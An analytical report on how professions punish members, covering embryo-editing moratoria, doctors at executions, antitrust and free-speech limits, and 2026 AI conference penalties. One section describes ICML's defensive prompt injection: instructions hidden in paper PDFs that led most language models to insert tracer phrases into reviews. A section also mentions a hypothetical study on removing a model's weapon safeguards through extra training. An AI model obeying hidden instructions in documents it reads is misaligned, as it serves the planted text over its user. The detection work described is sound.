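In May 2025 two scientific societies and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents more than 400 companies and institutions, called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted to deny academic or financial incentives to researchers who pursue it without approval and to restrict their access to equipment and materials (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). After the startups appeared, the three bodies went further and asked regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside the established rules (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

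That is a plain call for professional exclusion. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* noted that the original moratorium statement had no legal force, and few people seem to have followed the call for exclusion. Denecke and Hysolli were listed as speakers at a major synthetic biology conference in May 2026. The Hastings Center, a respected bioethics institute, invited Tie to debate embryo editing that April. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, began advising Preventive in October 2025 and still worked at the university six months later, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Preventive's team also includes one of the inventors of prime editing, a newer and more precise form of CRISPR.

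There are decent reasons not to shun these people. A debate can expose bad arguments, and Amato, who thinks some of the founders are naive about the risks, may make Preventive more careful. Tie says that Origin Genomics will work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. If scientists shun a company that works openly, the next one may prefer to work in secret, as He Jiankui did. But if most of the field declines to impose a penalty, its p is very low.

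The Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre, has more power over companies than a scientific society usually does, because it can refuse them licences they need. Scientists there developed prime editing and base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The institute told Undark that its written licences for CRISPR technologies prohibit any use for human germline modification, meaning changes that descendants inherit. Companies need a written licence for internal research, but non-profit institutions don't. The institute has less power in countries where it has no patents.

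### Whether the norm has held

The three children from He Jiankui's experiment are still the only known people whom scientists edited as embryos. In that narrow sense, the norm against such births has held for eight years, but it has not stopped startups from planning them as a business. According to BioCentury's *Gene editing companies say human germline editing ‘currently inappropriate’*, thirteen gene editing companies had earlier called germline editing "currently inappropriate" and said they worked only on treatments whose edits patients can't pass on to their children. The founders of the 2025 startups didn't need those companies' approval to raise money.

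Professional disapproval is probably only part of the reason no more gene-edited babies have been born. Neither Bootstrap Bio nor Manhattan Genomics closed because of a sanction. Denecke told WIRED that he couldn't interest enough investors. Stigma may have put some of them off, but so might the small market. Undark cites an estimate that couples who would almost certainly pass on a serious single-gene disorder to every embryo account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. Most other couples at risk can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Most of the profit would be in enhancement, which is also what disturbs critics most.

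The technology isn't ready either. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and not others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check. This problem may be getting smaller. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University and industry partners reported in June 2026 that base editing could correct two genes in human embryos relatively efficiently. The team cautioned that clinical use was still some way off. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026) still argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* for waiting at least ten years.

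Founders have already discussed how to get around American law if the method becomes reliable. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, the co-founder of another biotech company, told a meeting in Berkeley that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which are meant to give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way past the federal ban.

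Going abroad has worked for a related technique, "three-person IVF", in which an embryo carries a little DNA from a second woman. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it, according to an investigation summarised in *At meeting on guardrails for gene editing of human embryos*, from the Center for Genetics and Society. A criminal law and a confiscated passport blocked that route for He Jiankui, but an American founder faces neither once she is outside the country.

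### Risky pathogens

American policy on dangerous germs has the same gap. In 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and from 2014 to 2017 the government suspended funding for some research that makes pathogens more dangerous. An executive order of May 2025 again stopped federal money for the most dangerous of these experiments. A researcher who breaks the rules and the university that employs her can both lose current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. A university with hundreds of other grants therefore has a strong reason to watch its staff.

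For research without federal money, the order called on officials to draw up a strategy and propose legislation to fill the gaps. A private laboratory that keeps listed pathogens, such as Ebola virus, must already register with the government, regardless of who funds the work. So the law can reach private laboratories through the pathogens they keep, even when they have no federal grants to lose.

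### What biology has that frontier AI lacks

Cline's punishment depended on his need for public grants. Frontier labs pay for their own research, and companies now produce nearly all notable AI models, so a grant agency could punish mainly academics who aren't building them. A rule that held a whole institution responsible for one researcher's violation, as the pathogen order does, would deter a university far more than a company with no grants.

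Heritable editing also has to pass through a clinic. An edited embryo harms nobody while it is frozen, and it can't become a child unless a fertility doctor implants it. That doctor risks losing a licence, and anyone who does the work without one can go to prison, as He Jiankui did. An AI company can use a new model internally the day training ends, without approval from anyone whose licence is at risk. In engineering, the industrial exemption removed a similar checkpoint.

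By 2018, embryo editing was no longer a rare skill among biologists. In the Financial Times article *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026), Greely said that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done He Jiankui's experiment with enough money and stupidity. Barring one of them would leave many others able to do it. Training a frontier model takes far more equipment, which only a handful of companies have.

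Frontier AI is in one respect easier to control than embryo editing, because only a handful of companies do the research. This doesn't help a scientific society, since those companies don't need its money or its members' approval. It would help someone who can withhold what the companies need to train a model, such as advanced chips, much as the Broad Institute can withhold its licences.

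## When courts and legislatures overrule a profession

The scientists who called for a boycott of embryo editors ran little legal risk, partly because few colleagues joined in. If a boycott had cost the startups serious money, the founders might have sued. American law limits professional exclusion in three ways that matter for AI. Legislatures can protect work the state wants done, competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and the First Amendment restricts the speech government bodies may punish.

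### Doctors at executions

States that execute prisoners by lethal injection want doctors to monitor the prisoner, certify the death or find a vein when others have failed. The American Medical Association (AMA) has said since 1980 that it is unethical for doctors to take part. But it can only expel its members, and only about a fifth of American doctors belonged when *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (Alper, 2009) examined what those boards could do.

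In January 2007, the North Carolina Medical Board tried to enforce the AMA's rule on executions. Its policy allowed doctors to attend an execution but warned that "any verbal or physical activity" that facilitated it might be grounds for discipline. No other state medical board had made breaking the AMA's rule punishable, according to American Medical News (2009).

The threat seems to have worked before the board punished anyone. American Medical News (2007) reported that the state's corrections department sued the board in March 2007, saying it could no longer find doctors to help. But the department had an interest in exaggerating the problem, and the UNC School of Government lists the board's threat as only one of three legal issues holding up executions.

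The state supreme court ruled against the board in May 2009, four to three. A 1909 law required a doctor to be present at every execution, and the majority held that the board could not punish doctors for work the law provided for. The legislature had created the board, and letting the board discipline doctors merely for taking part "would elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly". The case was closer than this quotation suggests, because the board had tried to avoid the conflict by allowing doctors to be present.

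Courts elsewhere had reached similar results. In California, doctors sued in 1996 to revoke the licences of colleagues who took part in executions. The appeal court reasoned that the legislature could hardly have provided for doctors at executions and also exposed them to discipline for attending. In Georgia, the medical board refused to investigate, and the courts would not force it to. Alper found that the death penalty laws of all but two states allowed for some role for doctors, and that no American medical board had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection.

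### Shield laws

Some legislatures passed shield laws rather than leave the matter to the courts. These laws forbid a professional board to punish its members for a particular kind of work. Illinois passed one of the earliest after opponents of the death penalty filed a complaint in 1994 over the execution of the serial killer John Wayne Gacy.

Georgia's law followed a complaint against a doctor who helped place a catheter after prison staff repeatedly failed. The medical board dismissed the complaint, but the corrections department still asked for a law to prevent future complaints, according to Relias Media's *MDs who observe executions challenged*. Since July 2006, the Georgia Code's *Participation of Medical Professionals in Executions* (2006) has provided that taking part in an execution "shall not be the subject of any licensure challenge, suspension, or revocation."

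North Carolina legislators introduced a similar bill, *Execution/Physician Assistance Authorized* (2009), five weeks before the court ruled. The North Carolina General Assembly enacted a shield law, *Health care professional assistance*, in 2013 and amended it in 2025. The law protects doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and provides that carrying out an execution is not the practice of medicine. At least eight states had declared the same by 2009. New York's licensing office applied the same reasoning to the Guantánamo psychologist John Leso without a statute.

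In all three states, doctors ended up better protected after someone tried to have them punished. A profession can therefore lose power it might otherwise have kept if it threatens people whose work the state wants.

A case in Tennessee may soon test what power the profession still has to discipline doctors who take part in executions. The state's medical board has adopted the AMA's code only where it doesn't conflict with state law. In May 2026, a team there spent more than an hour trying to insert a backup line into a condemned man, Tony Carruthers, before the governor called off the execution. ABC News' *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics* (2026) reports that Carruthers's sister filed a complaint against the doctor who had tried to place a line in a central vein. She accuses him of violating medical ethics by taking part and of being unqualified,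 because he hadn't placed such a line in over a decade. The board may find it easier to act on the second charge, since a law that calls for a doctor at executions doesn't obviously protect that doctor from discipline for carelessness. The state's health department won't say whether it is investigating.

Sweeney (2026) reported in *After Failed Execution, Health Workers Say State’s Rules Flout Medical Ethics* that doctors and nurses in Tennessee want medical staff out of executions altogether. Alper argues that medical boards should not discipline doctors who take part, even where the law allows it. Under the usual method at the time, the second of three drugs paralysed the prisoner, so a failed anaesthetic could leave him in agony and unable to show it. A skilled doctor might notice the failure when a prison guard probably wouldn't.

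Alper worked at a death penalty clinic, and his conclusion suited his side, because lawyers for condemned prisoners were then arguing that states had to employ skilled staff. His objection is still fair and applies to AI. If a profession bars its members from work that goes ahead anyway, the people left doing it may be less careful. The objection fails if the work stops when the members withdraw, as some opponents of the death penalty hoped it would.

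### The anesthesiologists' certificate

The American Board of Anesthesiology is a private body, so the North Carolina ruling did not bind it. Nine months after that ruling, it adopted the AMA's rule on executions. The board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) allows it to revoke the certificate of an anesthesiologist who takes part in a lethal injection. Georgia's shield law covers only licences. North Carolina's covers authorities created by the state or governed by state law, which almost certainly excludes a national certifier, even one based in the state.

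Most hospitals require anesthesiologists to hold the certificate. Stein, in *Doctors' association draws line on lethal injections* (2010), reported that the board had not yet disciplined anyone but that several anesthesiologists described a chilling effect. One who had advised prison officials on doses said, "It sure will deter me." This evidence comes from only a few people, and the critics among them would not give their names.

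The case of the anesthesiologist Mark Dershwitz is better evidence. He had given expert opinions on lethal injection for 22 states and the federal government. In April 2014 Ohio announced that its lawyers had discussed a troubled execution with him and that the state was raising the doses. The announcement made it look as if he had helped design the new method, which the board's rules forbid. Ohio confirmed in a letter two days later that he played no part in the decision. He quit as an expert witness in June anyway, telling the Associated Press that "this is a risk that I choose not to take".

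The basic model explains this well. Ohio paid Dershwitz $3,500 a day for testimony, while the certificate protected his whole hospital career. If further testimony would have earned him $100,000 and losing the certificate would have cost him $3 million, the threat would have deterred him at any chance of punishment above about 3%. Paternoster's floor of around 30% came from research on ordinary crime, and one case can't refute it, but people with a lot to lose may well respond to much smaller risks.

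The policy did not end lethal injection. Other doctors don't need this board's certificate, and neither do the paramedics and nursing assistants whom some states use. Missourinet (2010) reported that the president of Missouri's anesthesiologists agreed with the board's stand on executions but objected to punishing a colleague for a legal procedure. According to The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011), two ethicists thought that societies like the AMA could expel doctors over executions but that a certifying body should not.

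The execution cases would not automatically protect AI researchers from a future licensing board, because no statute requires a company to train a more capable model. They would matter for work that a legislature had ordered, such as a military system. A shield law could protect everyone else, and a state that earns large tax revenues from AI companies would have a strong reason to pass one. A private certifier could probably keep disciplining researchers despite such a law, but this would matter only if employers cared about its certificate, and frontier labs don't require one.

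### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal per se, so a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement and the court won't consider justifications. They judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then offer a justification, and the court considers whether they could have achieved the same end with less harm. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times her losses.

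The leading case on professional ethics is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code forbade members to compete for a job on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe designs. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and did not examine whether the claim was true. It held that the test under the rule of reason is whether an agreement harms competition, and that Congress had already decided competition is good.

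The ruling left room for ethical rules that help a market work, such as a rule against deceiving clients. But it makes public safety a risky defence for rivals who agree to compete less, and AI companies that agreed to slow down would want to use that defence.

*Wilk v. American Medical Association* is closer to professional exclusion. The AMA had treated it as unethical for doctors to associate professionally with chiropractors, whom it considered unscientific. Chiropractors sued in 1976, won an injunction in 1987 and kept it on appeal in 1990. The courts accepted that the AMA was sincerely concerned about patients, but found that it had not shown why it needed a boycott rather than public education. An AI society that shunned developers would have to explain why publishing its objections wasn't enough.

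State boards once seemed safe from antitrust suits because competition law generally does not apply to a state acting as a regulator. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) narrowed that protection. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth or selling whitening products, and many stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it.

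North Carolina's medical board lost in court for defying the state, and its dental board lost because the state didn't supervise it enough. If a state filled an AI licensing board with frontier lab employees, a researcher or startup that the board excluded could sue unless officials with no stake in the market had reviewed the decision.

### Joint refusals to hire or publish

A lab that decides on its own not to hire people who have done dangerous research breaks no competition law, but rival labs that agree on a blacklist are restricting competition for workers. In 2010, the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies over agreements not to approach each other's staff. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle with the employees.

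A safety blacklist would have a better motive than those agreements, but it might still be illegal. The government treats bare agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers as illegal per se and can prosecute them as crimes. The labs could argue that the blacklist was part of a genuine joint safety programme and that the rule of reason should apply. Even then, they would have to overcome the precedent set by the engineers' case.

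Conferences face less legal risk. Selecting papers is their purpose, and courts have been slow to condemn the rules of professional associations without a full inquiry. The risk rises if several conferences share a blacklist, or if reviewers employed by one lab use the rules against a rival's papers. Even then, anyone challenging the ban would have to show harm to competition. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat expulsion from a buying cooperative as illegal per se without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed. A researcher who can post her paper online the same day would struggle to show either.

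Competition law is most tolerant of the exclusions that do researchers the least harm. Shutting a researcher out of every frontier lab would hurt her far more than refusing her paper, but it would also carry a serious legal risk that refusing the paper wouldn't. Even a weak lawsuit can frighten the volunteers who run a conference, though, so the law may also discourage exclusions that it allows.

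### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

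The alleged agreement took place mostly in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several labs called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

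The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The engineers' case helps the plaintiffs because a court that followed it would not let the companies argue that competition itself makes AI unsafe.

But the plaintiffs first have to prove there was an agreement. Four executives can each say that a slowdown would be good without committing their companies to one. Competition law also generally protects rivals who join in asking the government to act, which makes the July statement weak evidence. And subscribers would have to show they lost something, such as a better chatbot they would otherwise have had. On the public facts, the suit looks unlikely to succeed, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep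 their employers out of any joint plan to exclude people or halt projects.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in the essay, where he wrote that the government need not take part in safety talks between labs but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. By early December 2026, there was no public report of a waiver or a ruling in the lawsuit.

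A waiver from the administration might not achieve much. The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter that it doesn't intend to prosecute a plan, but customers could still sue. Only Congress could remove that risk. It has already reduced it for some joint research. If companies register a research venture with the government, courts judge them under the rule of reason, and they owe only actual damages if they lose. Labs could use that law to study safety together, but it would be a poor fit for an agreement to do less research.

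### When punishing a publication is punishing speech

The First Amendment binds only government bodies, including state licensing boards, public universities and federal research agencies. A private society does not violate it by expelling a member for something she wrote.

The Supreme Court tightened the limits on licensing boards in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as "conversion therapy". Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the lower courts treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

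On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by eight votes to one. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court held that a law regulating talk therapy based on the counsellor's viewpoint triggers strict scrutiny. The state must then prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

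Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Mauler and Osorio (2026), in *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, stress that the majority called its question "a narrow one". A Bloomberg Government commentary, *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, argues that the ruling dramatically shrinks professions' authority over what their members say. This disagreement matters less for AI research than it seems, because the majority professed to limit its decision to treatments that consist only of speech, and a research paper also consists only of speech. If anything, the case for protecting a paper is stronger, because its readers are not clients who rely on the author's care.

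In 2022, California made it unprofessional conduct for a doctor to give patients false information about COVID-19, which the law defined partly by "contemporary scientific consensus". Doctors challenged the law in court. One federal judge refused to block it, but another blocked it in January 2023 because doctors could not tell what the consensus was on a new disease. The legislature repealed it later that year. The law covered only what doctors told their own patients, so a ban on public statements would have been even harder to defend.

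Experts also disagree about which AI results are dangerous. The second of the six conditions is a clear definition of the offence, and a court could enforce that requirement here.

Whether a board's rule would survive a First Amendment challenge depends largely on which act it punishes. Training a model is mostly conduct, so a rule against training above some level of capability without approval would probably not count as a restriction on speech. A rule against publishing the method would restrict speech. It might survive strict scrutiny if it covered only, say, instructions for disabling a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons, but a rule that punished researchers for arguing that such safeguards are unnecessary would almost certainly fail. Code falls between conduct and speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source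 code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's billions of numerical weights for ideas, and courts have not settled whether releasing them counts as speech.

State boards would thus have most trouble punishing researchers who publish openly, and least trouble punishing secret training, which they would seldom see.

The First Amendment generally protects a private conference's choice of papers as an editorial decision, so a state shield law forcing it to accept a barred researcher's work would probably fail in court. But competition law can restrict even what a private society says. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court upheld an order forbidding the society to state that competitive bidding was unethical.

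The First Amendment also bars officials from coercing private companies into punishing people for their views, as the Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). A conference may reject a paper because its organisers think it dangerous, but if a federal agency threatened to cut the conference's funding unless it rejected the paper, the author could sue the agency.

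## What AI conferences and computing societies punish now

Conference organisers are free to reject papers they think are dangerous, but they very rarely do. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences, mostly punish people who cheat in the review process or carelessly let AI do their work. NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021, while ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because of how reviewers had used AI.

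### Ethics review at NeurIPS

Several reviewers assess each paper submitted to NeurIPS, a more senior researcher called the area chair weighs their opinions, and the program chairs make the final decision. Since 2020, the conference has also had ethics reviewers, with knowledge of subjects such as privacy, discrimination or law, who comment on papers flagged by the other reviewers for possible harm or improper conduct.

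Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, reported on its second year. Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one because its authors could not realistically have made the changes before the deadline for final versions, so even the single rejection was partly a matter of timing. (A separate track for datasets and benchmarks rejected one more paper, partly on ethical grounds.)

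The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The gap could be a hidden penalty, but some reviewers flagged papers they didn't like, for instance because the results were poorly presented. Those papers would probably have done badly anyway.

NeurIPS also ran a test that year that matters for any attempt to make dangerous research an offence. It sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers flagged 23 papers in the first set of reviews and 22 in the second, but only three were flagged in both.

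If the committees had flagged papers at random, both would have flagged about 0.6 of the same papers, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers themselves. But when one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other did too was only about 13%, so an author whose work worries one committee can't tell whether another would object. Even if every flag led to a rejection, 13% is well below Paternoster's floor of about 30%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three matches, and the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to about a third.

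Some of this disagreement was probably due to inattention. Reviewers had a box to tick and little guidance on when to tick it, and the chairs later searched for keywords and found papers on surveillance and face generation that nobody had flagged. Better instructions would help. But the ethics reviewers, whom the chairs had recruited for their expertise and asked to look for problems, also disagreed. Of the flagged papers that two of them assessed, both found no ethical issue in about 35%, and they split on another 26%.

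The next year's process produced more flags but hardly more penalties. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main track, of which 103 had no apparent ethical issue (*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). In the datasets track, reviewers flagged 81 papers and the ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31. The ethics chairs considered four of those severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to the track's chairs.

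In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.77%, down from 4.37% the year before, according to NeurIPS (2023). (Its 2022 figures, 362 in the main track and 112 for datasets, don't match the earlier count.) The chairs took the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be right for datasets, where the rate fell from 25% to 11%. The main track's rate fell only from 3.48% to 3.20%, and a change to the form now required reviewers to name a specific concern. In 2022 they had flagged 80 papers without naming one. Without those 80, the main track's 2022 rate would have been 2.7%, so flags with a stated reason became more common in 2023.

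The low number of rejections is deliberate. In 2021 the chairs wrote that their goal was "not to police submissions, but instead to prompt reflection". Luccioni and colleagues described the reviews as "not designed to be punitive or exclusionary", and preferred to educate authors rather than penalise them for technically important work. NeurIPS said again in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers that the process is not disciplinary. When it has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

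This is a sensible way to teach. Many of the flagged papers needed only a paragraph on their limitations or a different dataset, and authors have less reason to hide a problem if they expect a conversation rather than a penalty. Authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews in 2021, and some made significant improvements. But the process was never meant to deter anyone from a project, so it would be unfair to call it a failed deterrent.

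### What the NeurIPS code forbids

NeurIPS's written rules allow severe penalties. Under its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), someone who violates the code of ethics can lose a published paper and be banned from future conferences, and the organisers can report them to their university or employer and to other conferences. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper themselves, but the program chairs can in extreme cases, however good the science is.

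The code contains very few outright prohibitions that could trigger these penalties. It bars research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Under most of the rest, authors should consider whether someone could use their work to injure people, break into computers, discriminate or deceive. An author who considers the risk, writes a paragraph about it and publishes anyway has complied with the code.

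No clause covers work that makes AI systems much more capable, or that helps them do AI research without human supervision. The reviewers' form has a box for major concerns about "safety and security", so a reviewer could flag such a paper, but it isn't clear what rule the author would have broken. The same form reserves its top score for technically flawless papers with "groundbreaking impact". A method that made models far more capable could earn that score, so to deter such work a conference would have to start punishing papers it now rewards.

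### Hidden instructions at ICML

ICML's action in 2026 was much closer to a crackdown. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the two policies, one of which applied to each reviewer. Policy A banned any use of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they were happy with either.

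To catch violations, ICML hid instructions in the PDF of every submission that a language model would read but a person wouldn't see. The instructions were to include two particular phrases in the review. ICML drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being picked. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form, the review would usually contain both phrases. A person checked each suspicious review. The chairs calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A.

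ICML found 795 reviews that broke its rules, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. It deleted all these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews.

Only 398 of the 506 reviewers received the harshest penalty, losing a paper. They were "reciprocal reviewers", whom a submission's authors had designated to review other people's papers. When a reciprocal reviewer broke the rule, ICML desk-rejected the submission he was reviewing for. It rejected 497 papers this way, more than one per reviewer, so some people must have been designated for multiple submissions. The other 108 reviewers did not hold this role for any active submission. Agarwal and colleagues originally attributed the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and corrected the number on 26 March.

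Those 108 had done the same thing as the others but lost far less. A conference can punish people only by taking away something they want from it, and ICML had no paper from the 108 to reject under the rule.

The trap was also easy to avoid. A reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the chatbot's answer, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. But in ICML's tests, most language models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, so a reviewer who copied and pasted was likely to be caught. The 506 either hadn't heard of the trap or didn't believe it would catch them. Nobody knows how many other reviewers heard of it and wrote their own reviews, so we can't judge how well it worked as a deterrent.

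ICML was harsh on co-authors, who lost a paper over a review they had probably never seen. But the penalty gives each research team a reason to watch its own reviewer, much as the pathogen rules give universities a reason to watch their staff. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* page goes further and allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions if that author neglects reviewing or colludes. It also lets them keep a list of violators, which other conferences and journals can ask to see.

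### The other penalties of 2026

ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions, about 4%, for violations of procedure or content. Many of the rejected papers cited work that doesn't exist, a common mistake when authors let a language model write the references. ICLR used software to compare every reference with bibliographic databases and the web. Because the software produced many false alarms, at least three people reviewed each flagged paper before the organisers rejected it. Authors could appeal.

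ICLR also had to deal with threats and bribery. In November 2025, someone exploited a software bug to collect the names of anonymous authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers. According to ICLR (2025), outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them money. ICLR banned the person who had shared the names widely. It also banned community members who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers.

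ACL, the main conference on language processing, went further over invented references. In its final checks for 2026, it found them in more than 100 already accepted papers and rejected those papers, even though some authors might have booked their travel. It later decided that any resubmission would have to go through the normal process.

NeurIPS faced a harder case in its track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report a result. Authors could use AI for copy-editing but had to write the paper substantially themselves. NeurIPS (2026) ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, a program that estimates which passages an AI wrote. The chairs rejected 178 papers without review and, for another 123, asked the authors to prove by 15 June that they had followed the rule.

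| Conference | Ground for rejection | Papers rejected | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Reviewers used AI after agreeing not to | 497 | About 2% |
| ICLR 2026 | Procedural and content violations, including invented references | 779 | 4.0% |
| ACL 2026 | Invented references in accepted papers | More than 100 | Not published |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Text substantially written by AI | 178, with 123 more at risk | 18.4%, with 12.7% more at risk |
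| NeurIPS 2021, main track | Ethical grounds | 1 | 0.01% |

A submission to ICML was nearly 200 times as likely to be rejected under the reviewing rule as a submission to NeurIPS in 2021 was to be rejected on ethical grounds. This ratio doesn't show what share of dangerous papers conferences miss, because careless use of AI is probably far more common than seriously harmful research, and some authors may keep harmful work away from conferences altogether. But a researcher who wants to know what can get her paper rejected will learn from these numbers to worry about her references and her reviews.

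NeurIPS has also extended penalties to negligence. In 2025 it began threatening to reject the papers of reviewers who did very poor work. Under NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), area chairs can now lose their submissions or face a ban if they ignore their reviewers or write very poor summaries of the reviews. They also can't see the reviews of their own papers until they finish their assigned work. This penalty is mild but automatic and immediate, and Nagin's work on the certainty of punishment suggests it may change behaviour more than the threat of a ban.

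### Why dangerous research is harder to define

ICML's reviewers had agreed in advance not to use language models, and the reviews they submitted contained the evidence against them. Organizers could also check whether a cited paper existed. The conferences could prove these offences from their own files without predicting what anyone would do next.

To call research dangerous, a committee has to predict its effects. Suppose a paper written in good faith, perhaps by a safety researcher, shows that a few hours of extra training will make a freely available model willing to help with biological weapons. The paper helps people who want to misuse the model, but it also warns companies not to release similar models. A committee would have to estimate both effects and guess how soon somebody else would have found the method. Reasonable people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether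 to give the paper an award or prevent its publication.

Work that simply makes models more capable is even harder to judge than a dataset of people's faces, where NeurIPS reviewers can at least ask whether those people consented. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases sees a more efficient training method as a benefit, while one who expects AI to escape human control may see the same method as a threat because it works.

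For weapons research, NeurIPS avoids some of this difficulty by asking about a paper's primary goal. This standard covers a paper that openly presents a tracking method as a way to make missiles deadlier. It wouldn't cover a paper that uses the same method for drones that follow wildlife, or one from a frontier lab, which never states harm as its goal.

A numerical limit would be clearer, because a researcher would know beforehand whether her project exceeded it. A society could forbid members to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless an outside body has approved it. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on virus data could be more dangerous than a big one trained to write advertisements, and as methods improve, models need less computing power to reach the same abilities. Conferences would also have to rely on the figures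 that authors report.

The most workable offence is probably failing to take a required precaution. Security researchers already accept a duty to disclose weaknesses responsibly, which normally means telling a system's owner before the public. NeurIPS tells authors who find a weakness to follow the owner's disclosure procedures. A conference could also require authors to test a new method for certain dangerous uses, report the results and name an outsider who checked them. Reviewers can check for a test report much more easily than they can judge whether a method will lead to a catastrophe.

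The NeurIPS position paper rules show how this might work with a vague standard. The organizers concede that the phrase "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes" is ambiguous, so they set numerical thresholds. In the 123 less certain cases, they required authors to prove, with a history of drafts, that the ideas came before the AI's edits. They also rejected 22 papers with lower scores than the others because the authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. A conference could similarly punish a false statement about safety testing without settling how dangerous the research was.

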